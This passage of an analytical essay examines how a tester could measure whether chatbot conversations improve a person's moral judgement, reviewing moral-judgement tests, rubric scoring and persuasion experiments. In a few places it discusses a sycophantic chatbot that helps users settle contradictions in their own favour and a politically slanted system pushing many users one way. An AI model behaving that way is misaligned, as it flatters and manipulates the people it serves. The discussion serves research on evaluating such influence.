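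They add that better procedure would do real damage only if people tended to correct their views in the wrong direction, and they see no good reason to expect that if the procedure includes avoiding bias. But conversation with a chatbot gives a reason to expect it, because a sycophantic system might help each user settle every contradiction in the user's own favour. The employee, for example, might conclude that her cousin's case really is different. A system with a political slant could push millions of users the same way. The procedural standard is still the most useful of those considered so far, but a tester who relies on it must also check in which direction the chatbot pushes users' views.

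### Approving of one's own change

Perhaps the employee should decide whether her judgement has improved. Reflective endorsement means that a person approves of a change in her view after learning how it came about and thinking it over. Relying on it respects her authority over her own values and can expose changes that depended on her not knowing something. A participant in the Hong Kong experiment might well disown her new rating once she learned that her first rating had decided which side the chatbot took. The employee would have no such reason to disown a change that came from learning about the two stronger candidates.

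However, the person who gives the approval is the one whose values have changed. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss this "bootstrapping problem" with drugs that might alter people's moral dispositions. After treatment, the patient has no independent standpoint from which to judge whether it worked. They note that education raises the same difficulty, and so could a chatbot. Suppose a year of conversations persuades the employee that loyalty to family comes before everything else. She then reads an honest account of how the chatbot persuaded her, and she approves because, by her new values, the change was an improvement.

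Kumar and May describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small Kansas congregation notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals with hateful signs. She defended its views on Twitter for years before leaving in 2012, and has since explained publicly why she changed her mind. Nearly everyone outside the church would agree that her later views are better, but her own approval can't be what makes them better, because she also approved of her earlier views when she held them.

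### Which of the user's values count

A tester could avoid relying on the employee's reshaped self by judging the change by the values she held at the start. But by that standard, she could never improve on those values. Designers of personalised advisers face the same choice. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) calls it the anchoring problem.

Lang imagines an adviser that builds two models of its user, one of who she is now and one of who she wants to become. Its advice aims to close the gap, because an adviser that modelled only her present self would give her nothing to grow towards. But her idea of the person she wants to become may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and it will change. When she says something new about her values, the adviser can accept it and adjust, which Lang calls chasing the horizon, or it can "drop anchor" and hold her to her original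 values.

Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian who wants to return to the diet. A generous host offers her a meat dish, and she asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that this isn't who she is. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the beginning, or she may have changed her mind about meat. She may also still believe that eating meat is wrong, but be disowning that belief because the dish smells good. A fixed rule of always or never adjusting to such replies would make the adviser either go along with every excuse or treat every change of heart as weakness.

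It can be very hard to tell from what someone says whether a change in their moral views is an improvement. Giubilini and Savulescu described a user who abandons utilitarianism after her AI advisor tells her to give away much of her income. Lang points out that she may have discovered what she really believes, or she may have mistaken "I find this too hard" for "this theory asks too much".

Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. By default, the adviser supports the values the user has endorsed after deliberation, and asks her to explain any departure from them. It asks for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated, but it doesn't override her decisions. It also has to allow that a departure may reflect a better value than those she has endorsed. Huck's sympathy for Jim went against everything he had consciously endorsed, and Lang interprets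 such cases as people acting on values they don't yet fully understand.

It is unclear whether a real system could tell these cases apart. Asking for explanations also favours articulate people, who can make an excuse sound like a principle, and protects whichever values came first, including prejudices. Timing offers some evidence that doesn't depend on eloquence. If the employee began to care more about family loyalty in March and her cousin applied for a job in June, the change is less likely to be an excuse than if it began the week he applied. A tester can know this only by recording both her values and her aspirations before the conversations begin.

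### Moral progress in history

Some changes in moral opinion now look like improvements to almost everyone. Kumar and May define moral progress as the improvement of a society from a moral point of view, and leave open whether the standards are objective. They rely on cases they expect most ethicists to accept as progress, such as the decline of prejudice and the reduction of global poverty and animal suffering. By this standard, a person's moral judgement improves if it moves in the direction of known progress. The standard is attractive because people can be far surer that slavery was wrong than of any theory about why it was wrong.

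The idea of moral progress can seem self-congratulatory. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, says the idea sounds "not a little obtuse" at first, as though everything were now great, but that it need not mean this. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, recalls that the atrocities of the twentieth century discredited the idea before writers revived it over roughly the past decade.

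A more practical drawback for a tester is that participants already know the accepted answers. Someone can condemn slavery out of habit and still judge today's open questions badly. A tester in 1800 who used the accepted moral achievements of the day might have marked an abolitionist down. History is more useful for checking standards than for testing people. Huck Finn would have scored badly on agreement with local authorities, and a slaveholder who never wavered would have scored well on consistency, so neither standard is safe to use by itself.

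We might also learn from history what kind of conversation improves judgement. Kumar and May argue that reasoning has driven moral progress, especially among people who trust and respect each other. This reasoning includes applying principles, treating like cases alike, and taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what is right or feasible. For example, many straight people discovered that a friend or relative they already admired was gay, and reasoned that if there was nothing wrong with this person, there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. Phelps-Roper changed her mind through years of exchanges with people who pointed out contradictions in her beliefs. By her own account, their friendliness made her willing to listen, but she might never have changed without the arguments.

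Sceptics think that people mostly reach moral verdicts by gut feeling and invent the reasons afterwards. In well-known experiments by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, participants condemned harmless violations of taboos but struggled to say why. Kumar and May reply that people may be responding to a risk of harm they can't put into words, and that "incest is wrong" is already a reason for condemning a kiss between siblings. Other studies seemed to show that a foul smell or a bitter drink makes moral judgements harsher, but a later analysis that included unpublished results found a tiny effect at best.

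Kumar and May also have direct evidence that arguments can affect conduct. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned students in an ethics class to study an argument for vegetarianism or one for giving to charity, then tracked the students' meal voucher purchases. Those who had studied the vegetarian argument bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks, which is hard to explain with a pure rationalisation theory.

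A small effect on what people eat for lunch doesn't show that moral reasoning caused changes as large as the abolition of slavery. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine a closely related theory that Kumar developed with Richmond Campbell, and conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress. Part of the evidence for the theory comes from pairs of dilemmas about a runaway trolley. People who first considered pushing a man to his death to save five others rated the milder act of diverting the trolley with a switch differently from people who saw the switch case first. Kumar and Campbell took this as a sign that people were treating like cases alike. Rehren and Blunden note that there are other explanations, and that the difference averaged only half a point on a seven-point scale.

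They find the historical evidence no stronger. A society may become better informed and less prejudiced over the same decades even if the people who became better informed are not the ones who became less prejudiced. The order may also be the reverse of what the theory requires, since people who have already lost a prejudice are more likely to make friends in the group they were prejudiced against. Rising prosperity or pressure to conform could have produced both changes.

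Rehren and Blunden's conclusion leaves Kumar and May's account possible but unproven, which is fair for now. A tester therefore shouldn't treat a long, friendly exchange of reasons as an improvement in itself. Kumar and May acknowledge that arguments can spread because they suit a group's interests, and that copying others can keep bad customs going. Trust makes people more receptive to bad arguments as well as good ones.

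### What realists and anti-realists can both accept

A false belief about who applied for the job makes the employee's judgement worse on both the realist and the constructivist view, because it makes it harder for her to find the moral facts, if there are any, and to work out what her own values imply. Contradicting herself, or changing her verdict because of a difference in wording that she considers irrelevant, has much the same effect. Understanding the other people involved is almost as uncontroversial an improvement. Realists will say that it shows her what is morally at stake, and constructivists can agree as long as she gives other people's interests some weight, as nearly everyone does.

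Moral realists and constructivists disagree about a bigot whose beliefs are consistent. A realist can say he is mistaken. A constructivist like Street may have to grant that he has made no mistake by his own standards, though she can still condemn him by hers. A tester who doesn't want to count his judgement as good must add a moral assumption, which both sides can adopt even though they will understand it differently. Giubilini and Savulescu defend the basic limits on their artificial moral advisor similarly, noting that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life without first settling whether morality is objective.

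Before the employee talks to the chatbot, then, a tester could write down what would count as better judgement in her case:

- She has fewer false beliefs about the promotion, and can name unknown facts that would matter, such as whether anyone stronger wanted the job.
- She can describe what is at stake for the manager, the relative and the other candidates in terms that they would recognise.
- She judges matching cases alike, including one in which she would benefit, or names a difference that she would still accept if it counted against her.
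- Her verdict responds to changes in the facts she considers important, but not to changes in wording or order.
- She still approves of the change in her view after learning how the chatbot was instructed and what it left out.
- She does not give anyone's interests less weight because of race, sex or religion. This is the tester's own moral assumption, and the tester should say so.

The list doesn't require her to condemn or excuse the promotion. Her approval of the change doesn't prove that her judgement improved, but if she disowns the change, the tester shouldn't claim an improvement, even though this will miss some real ones. The tester also needs to decide in advance how to treat mixed results, for example if she becomes better informed but less consistent. A cautious rule would be to claim an improvement only if she does better on at least one of the first four points, does worse on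 none of them, and meets the last two.

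## Choosing a test of moral judgement and reading its scores

Psychologists designed the best-known tests of moral judgement to study how people's moral thinking develops, and researchers built many of the newer ones for language models. A person's score on any of these tests can rise without their judgement improving, so a tester needs to know what produces the score.

### Tests based on Kohlberg's stages

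In the 1950s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that moral reasoning develops through six stages, two at each of three levels. At the pre-conventional level, people think about punishment and personal advantage. At the conventional level, they think about other people's approval and about law and order. At the post-conventional level, they appeal to rights and to principles they could use to criticise the law.

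In Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, an interviewer presents a dilemma, most famously whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and keeps asking the person to explain their answer. A trained scorer then matches the person's reasons to the stages, and the verdict itself doesn't affect the score. If the interview were about the promotion, the employee might give a pre-conventional reason, such as "the manager will be in trouble if head office finds out". A conventional reason would be "a firm can't function if managers ignore its rules", and a post-conventional one would be "every candidate should be able to accept the procedure as fair".

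The interview makes people produce their own reasons, and follow-up questions can expose a memorised argument. But it assumes that later stages are better and that people's explanations show how they really reached their verdicts. Georg Lind, a psychologist who developed a rival test, objects that the evidence is doubly subjective, since people describe their own reasoning and scorers then interpret those descriptions.

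Researchers now also apply the stages to language models. A study of models playing teachers (*EMNLP*, 2025) gives raters a guide for placing each answer at one of the six stages. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used a model as the scorer and tested whether the stage changed with the instructions, one of which was to answer as a moral philosopher. The same question arises with people, because the employee could pick up a philosopher's way of talking from a chatbot without reasoning any differently.

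James Rest's Defining Issues Test replaces the interview with a questionnaire. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Timmy, a software engineer, has promised to officiate at his best friend's wedding but has just found a bug that threatens customers' privacy. The respondent says what Timmy should do, or that she can't decide. She then reads twelve statements, such as "Will Timmy get fired by his organization if he doesn't fix the bug?", and ranks the four that mattered most to her decision.

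Each statement belongs to a stage. The statement she ranks first gets 40 points, the second 30, the third 20 and the fourth 10. Her P-score is the average number of points per dilemma that go to statements from stages 5 and 6. If she ranks a stage 5 statement first, a stage 6 statement third, and statements from lower stages second and fourth, she scores 60 out of 100 on that dilemma.

The current version of the DIT takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*. Nobody has to interpret the answers, and there are decades of data on the test. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) lists six signs that such a test is valid, including higher scores after ethics teaching and correlations with helpful behaviour and civil libertarian attitudes. Someone who doesn't share those attitudes could fairly complain that the test treats a political outlook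 as moral maturity. A chatbot that made its users more libertarian about protest or free speech might also raise their scores.

The questionnaire is easier to coach for than the interview, because respondents only have to recognise a high-stage statement, not defend one. It includes some irrelevant statements, which can help identify careless respondents but not those who have learned that statements about rights and justice score well.

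Lind's Moral Competence Test measures whether people can recognise a good argument on the side they oppose. In *Moral competence and the democratic way of living*, Lind defines moral competence as the ability to judge and act by one's own moral principles and to settle conflicts by discussion instead of force. For each of two dilemmas, the respondent says how far she agrees with the main character's decision, then rates six arguments for it and six against it. Each set of six has one argument from each of Kohlberg's stages.

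A test-taker's score is the percentage of the variation in her ratings that the arguments' stages account for. She scores 100 if her ratings depend only on the stage of the argument, and 0 if she gives top marks to every argument for her own side and bottom marks to every argument against it.

This test is well suited to the employee, who has a motive to think badly of her manager. A sycophantic chatbot that gave her more arguments for her own side wouldn't raise her score. But the formula would also give 100 to someone who consistently liked arguments about punishment best, so a tester also has to check which stages she prefers. She could still raise her score artificially if a chatbot advised her to rate principled arguments for the other side highly.

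### Process dissociation

Some tests are based on patterns in people's verdicts, regardless of their reasons. Many experiments measure utilitarian judgement by how often someone accepts a harm that prevents a greater one. But a person may accept such harms because she cares about the people saved, or because harming someone doesn't bother her much. To separate these explanations, Conway and Gawronski adapted process dissociation, a technique from memory research, in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (2013).

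The standard set has ten dilemmas, each in two versions. In the incongruent version of one dilemma, soldiers will murder a group of hidden townspeople unless someone smothers a crying baby. Killing the baby brings a net benefit, so concern for outcomes inclines people towards it, while aversion to causing harm inclines them against it. In the congruent version, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so killing the baby brings no net benefit and both motives incline people against it.

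The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to causing harm decides the answer with probability D. When neither does, she accepts the harm. Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni (2017), in *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, give the equations from the 2013 paper:

- rejection rate on congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D
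- rejection rate on incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

U is therefore the congruent rate minus the incongruent rate, and D is the incongruent rate divided by (1 − U). Suppose the employee rejects the harm in nine of the ten congruent dilemmas and five of the ten incongruent ones. Then U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and D = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Both are higher than the averages in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (2025), which were 0.19 for U and 0.47 for D.

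If she rejected every congruent harm and accepted every incongruent one, U would be 1 and the formula for D would divide zero by zero. Concern for outcomes would explain all twenty of her answers, so none of them would show how she answers without it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used the method to study chatbots' influence, excluded five participants for this reason. Excluding such people after a conversation is a problem because they may be the ones the chatbot influenced most.

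Near that point, a single answer can also change D a lot. Suppose she rejects all ten congruent harms and just one of the ten incongruent harms. Her U is 0.9, and her D is 0.1 / 0.1, or 1, the same D as for someone who rejects all twenty harms. If she had accepted one of the congruent harms, her D would be 0.5. A tester should report the raw rejection rates alongside U and D, so that readers can see when one answer has caused a large change.

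Neither score measures how well anyone judges. A change in either is a change of outlook, and the test offers no way to decide which outlook is better. If a chatbot persuades the employee to accept more harms that save lives, her U rises. A utilitarian would probably approve, but a deontologist who believes that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever good it does would think her judgement had got worse. Their views would be reversed if she became less willing to cause harm and her D rose.

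Conway and Gawronski found that people with a higher D tended to show more empathic concern and to take other people's perspectives more, while people with a higher U tended to enjoy thinking hard. People with higher scores on either also tended to care more about being moral. Conway's *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* reports that people with more psychopathic or Machiavellian traits accepted more harm because their D was low, not because their U was high. Separating the two inclinations is therefore useful, since a simple count of accepted harms would have made callous people look like principled utilitarians. But these differences between people don't show that raising someone's D would make her kinder. U can also change for reasons unrelated to values. In one of Conway and Gawronski's experiments, it fell when participants had to do something else at the same time.

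The labels "congruent" and "incongruent" also depend on assumptions, as *Social class and moral judgment* acknowledges. In *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, 78.5% of participants accepted an abortion to avoid a possible socioeconomic burden. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to reject it and had to drop the dilemma. People may also reject a harm simply because they prefer not to act. A later model by Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, estimates this preference separately.

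### Scoring what people notice and write

None of these tests would show whether the employee realised that she didn't know who else had applied. The dilemmas state the moral problem, but in ordinary life people first have to notice it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, call the ability to pick out the morally important facts "moral sensitivity". Of the 69 papers they surveyed that evaluated language models, only one gave the models raw information to sift, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

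For people, the easiest measure of ethical sensitivity is a self-rating like the one Seo and colleagues used, but a person can raise that score just by becoming more confident. A better test would describe an ordinary week in an office, mention the promotion among many other events, and ask what the reader would want to look into. The instructions shouldn't mention ethics, since that would tell the reader what to look for. Someone who saw wrongdoing everywhere would score well on this test, so the tester should include some weeks without wrongdoing and deduct marks for false alarms.

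To score written answers, a tester needs a rubric, a list of criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Most criteria concern whether the answer identifies the relevant considerations and reasons about them clearly and logically. The rest concern whether its advice is helpful and harmless.

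A rubric for the promotion case might have a weight of 3 for seeing the manager's conflict of interest, 2 for asking who else applied, and −2 for recommending that the employee spread rumours about the relative. A respondent who sees the conflict (3 points), doesn't ask about other applicants (0) and doesn't recommend spreading rumours (2) gets 5 out of 7 points.

A rubric can score answers without favouring one verdict. For 30 of the scenarios, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong answers for opposite conclusions, and the average scores were almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. Two human graders also agreed well on which criteria an answer met. But long answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion, so Chiu and colleagues also report scores adjusted for length. The employee may well write more after months of reading a chatbot's long replies, so a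 word limit would be a simple precaution.

The wording of the criteria can make an even bigger difference. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had language models check 11,450 of the criteria against MoReBench's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. The models rewrote 44% of them. Many of the originals had combined several demands, for example by asking for something both "suitable and humane". The average score of 13 language models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers had not changed.

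Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models reason better than the original scores suggested. They may be right, but the new criteria could also be too easy, since the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Either way, a score of 70 or 90 means little by itself. A tester can compare scores only if they come from the same rubric, and should settle the rubric's wording before anyone talks to the chatbot.

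Zhu and Lazar also found that models' answers left out many considerations that the models could list when asked to write a rubric. People may do the same, so the employee may be aware of a point she leaves out. After she has written her answer, the tester could ask her what else might matter and score that reply separately.

### The five-part scheme

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference (IASEAI), divide moral competence into five tasks:

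- picking out the morally relevant features of a case
- weighting them, with weights that add up to 100
- giving reasons why each one matters
- combining the reasons into an overall judgement
- saying what further information might be relevant

The employee might give 60 to the manager's conflict of interest, 30 to the other candidates' lost chance and 10 to the relative's poor record. She would then explain these numbers, reach a verdict and, ideally, ask who else had applied.

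Kilov and colleagues built the scheme to test language models, but they also had people answer the questions. Members of the public compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each task. On twelve published scenarios, all six models did at least as well as lay people. On twelve new stories without morally loaded language, three of the six did significantly worse than lay people at picking out the relevant features. These models are now old, but the contrast is still a reason for caution about using published scenarios, which may be familiar and which point out the moral problem.

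The scheme should work for people too, since it covers several of the points a tester would want to check, including awareness of unknown facts, and doesn't require a particular verdict. The scoring would need to change, though, because choosing between two answers only ranks them, and both could be poor. On average, about 73% of raters chose the majority's answer, but this agreement is weaker than it looks, because with around ten raters per comparison, random choices would produce about 62%.

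It is also unclear how well the lay raters could recognise good answers. Professional philosophers scored no better than lay people on the new stories, perhaps because training in philosophy doesn't help much with everyday cases, or perhaps because the raters couldn't tell when it had helped. The comparison is also weak evidence about typical people, because Kilov and colleagues used only the best answer from each group to each story.

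Raters could compare the employee's answers from before and after the conversations, and also score each answer against a fixed rubric. Even then, a single oversight would lower several scores, because if she misses the conflict of interest at the start, she can't weigh it or explain it later. To avoid this, the tester could record what she noticed and then give everyone the same list of the case's features for the remaining tasks.

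### Coaching, unseen cases and blind scoring

If a chatbot often talks to the employee about conflicts of interest, stakeholders and fair procedures, she will probably use these terms in her next test, and her score may rise whether or not she understands them. Chatbots are well equipped to teach this vocabulary. Khandelwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored like a graduate student on the Defining Issues Test.

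A higher score could also come from real learning. Rest and colleagues count a rise after ethics teaching as evidence that their test works, and a chatbot might teach ethics well. To tell learning from coaching, the tester needs cases that the employee hasn't discussed, including some where the new vocabulary is misleading. For example, if a manager left the selection panel as soon as his relative applied, and the employee still objects that he had a conflict of interest in choosing, she has probably learned the phrase without understanding it.

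The classic dilemmas are poorly suited to this purpose because chatbots can discuss them at length. Chiu and colleagues planned to keep half of MoReBench's scenarios private. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) shows how to produce new cases in bulk. Kumar and Jurgens took 16 dilemmas from Kohlberg's, Rest's and Lind's tests and had a language model write nine variants of each, one for each of nine influences on moral decisions, such as emotions, culture and legality, which produced 144 new dilemmas.

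The cases in the second test have to match those in the first in more than topic. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) found that people scored higher on D and lower on U when the harm was a means of preventing something worse than when it was a side effect. If the second test contained more side-effect cases than the first, U would tend to rise even if the chatbot had not changed anyone's outlook.

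Scorers should not know whether an answer came from before or after the conversations, or whether its writer had used a chatbot. Otherwise they may find the improvement they expect. Removing names and dates may not be enough, because an answer can sound like a chatbot. Kilov and colleagues suggest having a language model rephrase people's answers into a common style. The model might also improve the reasoning, so someone who isn't scoring should compare the new versions with the originals. The rubric should reward ideas however people express them. "He shouldn't be choosing when his own family is in the running" deserves as much credit as "conflict of interest".

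### Matching the test to the standard

A good test for the employee would be an unlabelled office story followed by the five tasks, scored blind against a fixed rubric. The tester could check the employee's consistency by adding a matched pair of cases, one about a manager's relative and one about her own cousin. Changing only the race or sex of the candidates would help show whether she gives everyone's interests equal weight. None of the instruments records reflective endorsement, so the tester would have to ask about it separately.

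| Instrument | Standard of improvement it can inform | What the score leaves open | How it can rise without better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Judgment Interview | Better procedure, for those who accept Kohlberg's order of stages | Whether the stated reasons led to the verdict | Talking like a philosopher |
| Defining Issues Test | Better procedure, but only in recognising principled considerations | Whether the person could produce or apply them | Picking statements about rights and justice |
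| Moral Competence Test | Consistency, and less bias towards one's own side | Whether the person prefers good arguments | Deliberately praising principled arguments on the other side |
| Process dissociation | None directly; it describes a change of outlook | Whether the new outlook is better | Any rise in U or D, since neither measures quality |
| Ethical sensitivity task | Better procedure and closer to an ideal observer's knowledge | How well the person weighs what she notices | Treating everything as a moral problem |
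| Rubric scoring | Better procedure; agreement with right answers only if the rubric includes a verdict | The value of good points missing from the rubric | Longer answers and stock phrases |
| Five-part scheme | Better procedure, including awareness of missing facts | How good an answer is, if raters only choose between two | A more polished style |

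## Designing the experiment

Suppose the employee scores higher on a good test after a month of talking to a chatbot. She might have improved anyway, by thinking about the promotion on her own or talking it over with her sister, or she might have taken the first test on a bad day. To find out what the chatbot contributed, a tester has to know how similar people score without it.

Two teams published experiments in April 2026 on whether chatbots can change moral judgements. Neither tried to improve anyone's judgement, but anyone testing for improvement would face the same design problems.

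### Five-minute conversations

In the Hong Kong experiment, Teng and colleagues put each of 53 participants through eight rounds. At the start of a round, the participant read one line describing a wrong and had 13 seconds to rate how immoral it was. She then talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and rated the same wrong again. The conversation was about the wrong in half of the rounds and about something neutral, such as whether she preferred dogs or cats, in the other half. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight wrongs again online.

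The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was high and for strictness if it was low, mainly by asking questions and drawing comparisons. To make a participant more lenient, it might ask about the pressure on the wrongdoer, and to make them stricter, it might ask who else the act had harmed.

Of the 47 people who returned, only 26 had rated any of the wrongs they discussed low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter judgement. Among these 26, low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the conversation, and high ratings fell from 7.49 to 7.10.

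Which way the chatbot pushed depended on the first rating, so it nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where ratings tend to drift anyway.

### Regression to the mean

When people take the same measurement twice, those with extreme first scores tend to have less extreme second scores, even if nothing about them has changed. This is called regression to the mean. A participant who rates the promotion at 3 may be expressing a settled view, but chance probably played a part too; perhaps she read the line too quickly. Chance is unlikely to affect her second rating as strongly in the same direction, so that rating will probably be closer to the average. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that this change is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group.

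The same thing could mislead a firm that gave chatbot training to the staff with the lowest scores on an ethics test. Their average would probably rise even if the training was useless.

A simple formula estimates the drift:

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Here r is the retest correlation, which measures how closely people's second ratings follow their first. If r is 1, there is no drift, and if r is 0, the best guess for everyone's second rating is the average. In their review of health research, *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues (2026) found several corrections of this kind.

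For moral judgements, r seems to be about 0.7 over about a week. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge the same six life-and-death dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. They changed the characters' names in between so that people would be less likely to remember their answers. Nobody tried to persuade the participants, but 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. The average correlation was 0.66.

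In the Hong Kong experiment, the average first rating among the people who returned was 6.06. If the correlation r was 0.7 and the chatbot persuaded nobody, the low ratings should have risen to 6.06 + 0.7 × (3.19 − 6.06) = 4.05, and the high ratings should have fallen to 6.06 + 0.7 × (7.49 − 6.06) = 7.06. The table compares these predictions with the results for the 26 people who had both low and high ratings. It also gives the predictions for a correlation of 0.9.

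| First rating | Expected without persuasion, r = 0.7 | Expected without persuasion, r = 0.9 | Actual, right after the conversation | Actual, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.19 | 4.05 | 3.48 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| 7.49 | 7.06 | 7.35 | 7.10 | 6.97 |

If r is 0.7, drift alone would account for about two-thirds of the immediate rise in the low ratings and all of the immediate fall in the high ones. But 0.7 is probably too low for two ratings given a few minutes apart, because most people will still remember their first number. If r is 0.9, about one point of the rise and a quarter of a point of the fall can be attributed to the chatbot. The immediate effect therefore looks real, at least for strictness. After two weeks, 0.7 is a more reasonable assumption, and the effect on the high ratings may be small or absent.

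These estimates are rough because they use a correlation from a different set of dilemmas and depend on which average the ratings drift towards. In a pilot study, other people's average ratings of the eight wrongs were only 4.6 to 4.9. Using 4.8 in the formula instead of 6.06 makes the rise in low ratings look more like persuasion and the fall in high ratings look less like it. A tester would do better to measure the drift directly in people whom nobody has tried to persuade.

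Teng and colleagues did something close to this in their supplement. They split the wrongs from the neutral rounds by whether participants had first rated them above or below five, and compared each group with the discussed wrongs first rated on the same side of five. Right after the conversations, only the ratings of the discussed wrongs had changed. This is good evidence that the immediate change wasn't regression to the mean.

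The check is less reassuring about the following two weeks. Undiscussed wrongs with high first ratings fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if one set of ratings stays the same and the other falls towards it, the gap between them is closing. To find out how much persuasion was left, they would have had to compare the change from the first rating to the last in matched sets of discussed and undiscussed wrongs, and they don't report that comparison. For the low ratings, the change over the two weeks did not differ significantly between discussed and undiscussed wrongs (p = .12).

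One of their main measures, the "persuasion index", has a related flaw. It counts any movement in the chatbot's chosen direction as positive, and for discussed wrongs that direction is nearly always towards the middle of the scale. For undiscussed wrongs, it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so drift towards the middle from the two ends tends to cancel out. The index would therefore be higher for discussed wrongs even if the chatbot had no effect.

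The abstract also says the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The standardised effect sizes were larger at the later test, but the ratings themselves had not changed significantly since the conversations (p > .999 among the 26 people and p = .69 among the 47). Among the 47, the high ratings fell by another 0.17 points in that time, and ratings of the undiscussed wrongs fell by 0.17 too.

Randomly assigning which way the chatbot argued would have avoided all this uncertainty. Suppose a hundred people rate the promotion at 8, and the chatbot argues for leniency with a random half of them and for strictness with the rest. With an average of 6.06 and an r of 0.7, both halves would drift to about 7.4 even without the arguments. If one half ended at 7.0 and the other at 7.8, the arguments would explain the difference, because the drift is the same for both.

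### Chatbots with a fixed moral outlook

Lyu and colleagues did assign people at random. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from overall consequences. In their first experiment, participants first judged the twenty process dissociation dilemmas alone, which gave each person a D score for aversion to causing harm and a U score for concern for outcomes. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all twenty alone again. Of 160 recruits, 124 stayed to the end and gave usable answers.

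The two groups started with similar scores. After the conversations, the group that had talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher D scores (d = 0.90), and the group that had talked to the outcome-based chatbot had higher U scores (d = 0.98). Here d, which is different from the D score, is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Regression to the mean can't explain these differences, because it would affect both groups in the same way.

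Two weeks later, the gap in D scores had shrunk by about two-fifths, to 0.53, and the gap in U scores by about a quarter, to 0.73. These are larger losses than Lyu and colleagues' phrase "only slight decay" implies. They also suggest that the outcome-based chatbot's influence lasts longer, because the drop in D among users of the other chatbot (0.23) was statistically significant and the drop in U among users of the outcome-based one (0.16) was not. This is weak evidence, since the two drops were similar in size.

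The lasting part of the effect is hard to interpret because participants faced the same twenty dilemmas each time. Someone who had decided, after a long discussion, that smothering the crying baby was wrong could have just remembered her answer. Lyu and colleagues think participants had internalised the chatbots' arguments, and they may be right, but memory would produce the same scores.

The first experiment also lacked a comparison group that used no chatbot, so it can show that the choice of chatbot matters, but not how using either one compares with using none.

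Dropouts could also have biased the results. Thirty-four people, 21% of the recruits, missed at least one stage. If people who disliked the rule-based chatbot's arguments were more likely to leave, the chatbot would look more persuasive than it was. The groups ended up at similar sizes, 60 and 64, which is mildly reassuring, but people may have left each group for different reasons. A tester should report how many people each group lost after assignment, and whether those who left had different first scores from those who stayed.

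Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher D scores (d = 0.77) and lower U scores (d = 0.75). People who talked to the outcome-based chatbot had higher U scores (d = 0.67) and about the same D scores.

### What to compare the chatbot with

In the Hong Kong experiment, participants who discussed the promotion spent five minutes thinking about the manager, while those who chatted about dogs and cats did not. The first group might have changed their ratings after any discussion of the promotion, or after five minutes alone with pen and paper. Lyu and colleagues' comparison group judged the dilemmas alone, but they were not required to spend as long on each one as the people in conversation did.

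To separate these explanations, a tester could assign people at random to four groups:

- One group discusses a set of cases with the chatbot.
- Another thinks about the same cases alone for the same length of time, and writes down reasons for and against each verdict.
- Another discusses them with a person who has the same instructions as the chatbot.
- The last reads a neutral text on a different subject, which takes just as long.

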